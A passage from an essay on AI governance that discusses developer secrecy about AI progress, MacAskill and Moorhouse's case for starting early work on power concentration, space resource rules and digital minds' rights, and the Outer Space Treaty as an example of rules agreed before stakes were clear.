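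A shared timetable would be harder to draw up for AI because developers keep much of their progress secret. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledges that outsiders find it difficult to judge the pace. Publishing more of the data could help suppliers and governments plan, though it might also help competitors go faster.

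### What has to start early

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI could plausibly compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast while people think and decide at their usual speed. The 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would then last about 31 hours.

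One response is to leave difficult problems until AI can help solve them. The same reasoning can lead a researcher to wait for a faster computer, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept it for some problems. It fails when a problem arrives before AI can help, or when the chance to influence the outcome disappears first. Their examples include a small group using AI to seize power, new weapons, and the first rules about who owns resources in space or what rights digital minds should have. A country or company that gains a decisive lead may have little reason to accept limits it would have agreed to while the result was uncertain.

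They therefore want people to begin some work now, such as preventing an extreme concentration of power, drafting basic rules for space, and building AI tools that help officials reason and decide faster. Much of this would be worth doing even if AI progress slowed. Other measures would be costly if the acceleration never came, so the case for them depends much more on how likely it is.

Collingridge's difficulty also applies to early rules. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967, two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon. Governments could agree to ban national claims on the Moon and nuclear weapons in orbit partly because nobody yet had much to lose. But the treaty does not clearly settle whether a company may own what it mines on the Moon. That question hardly seemed urgent in 1967, and several governments have since passed their own laws on it.
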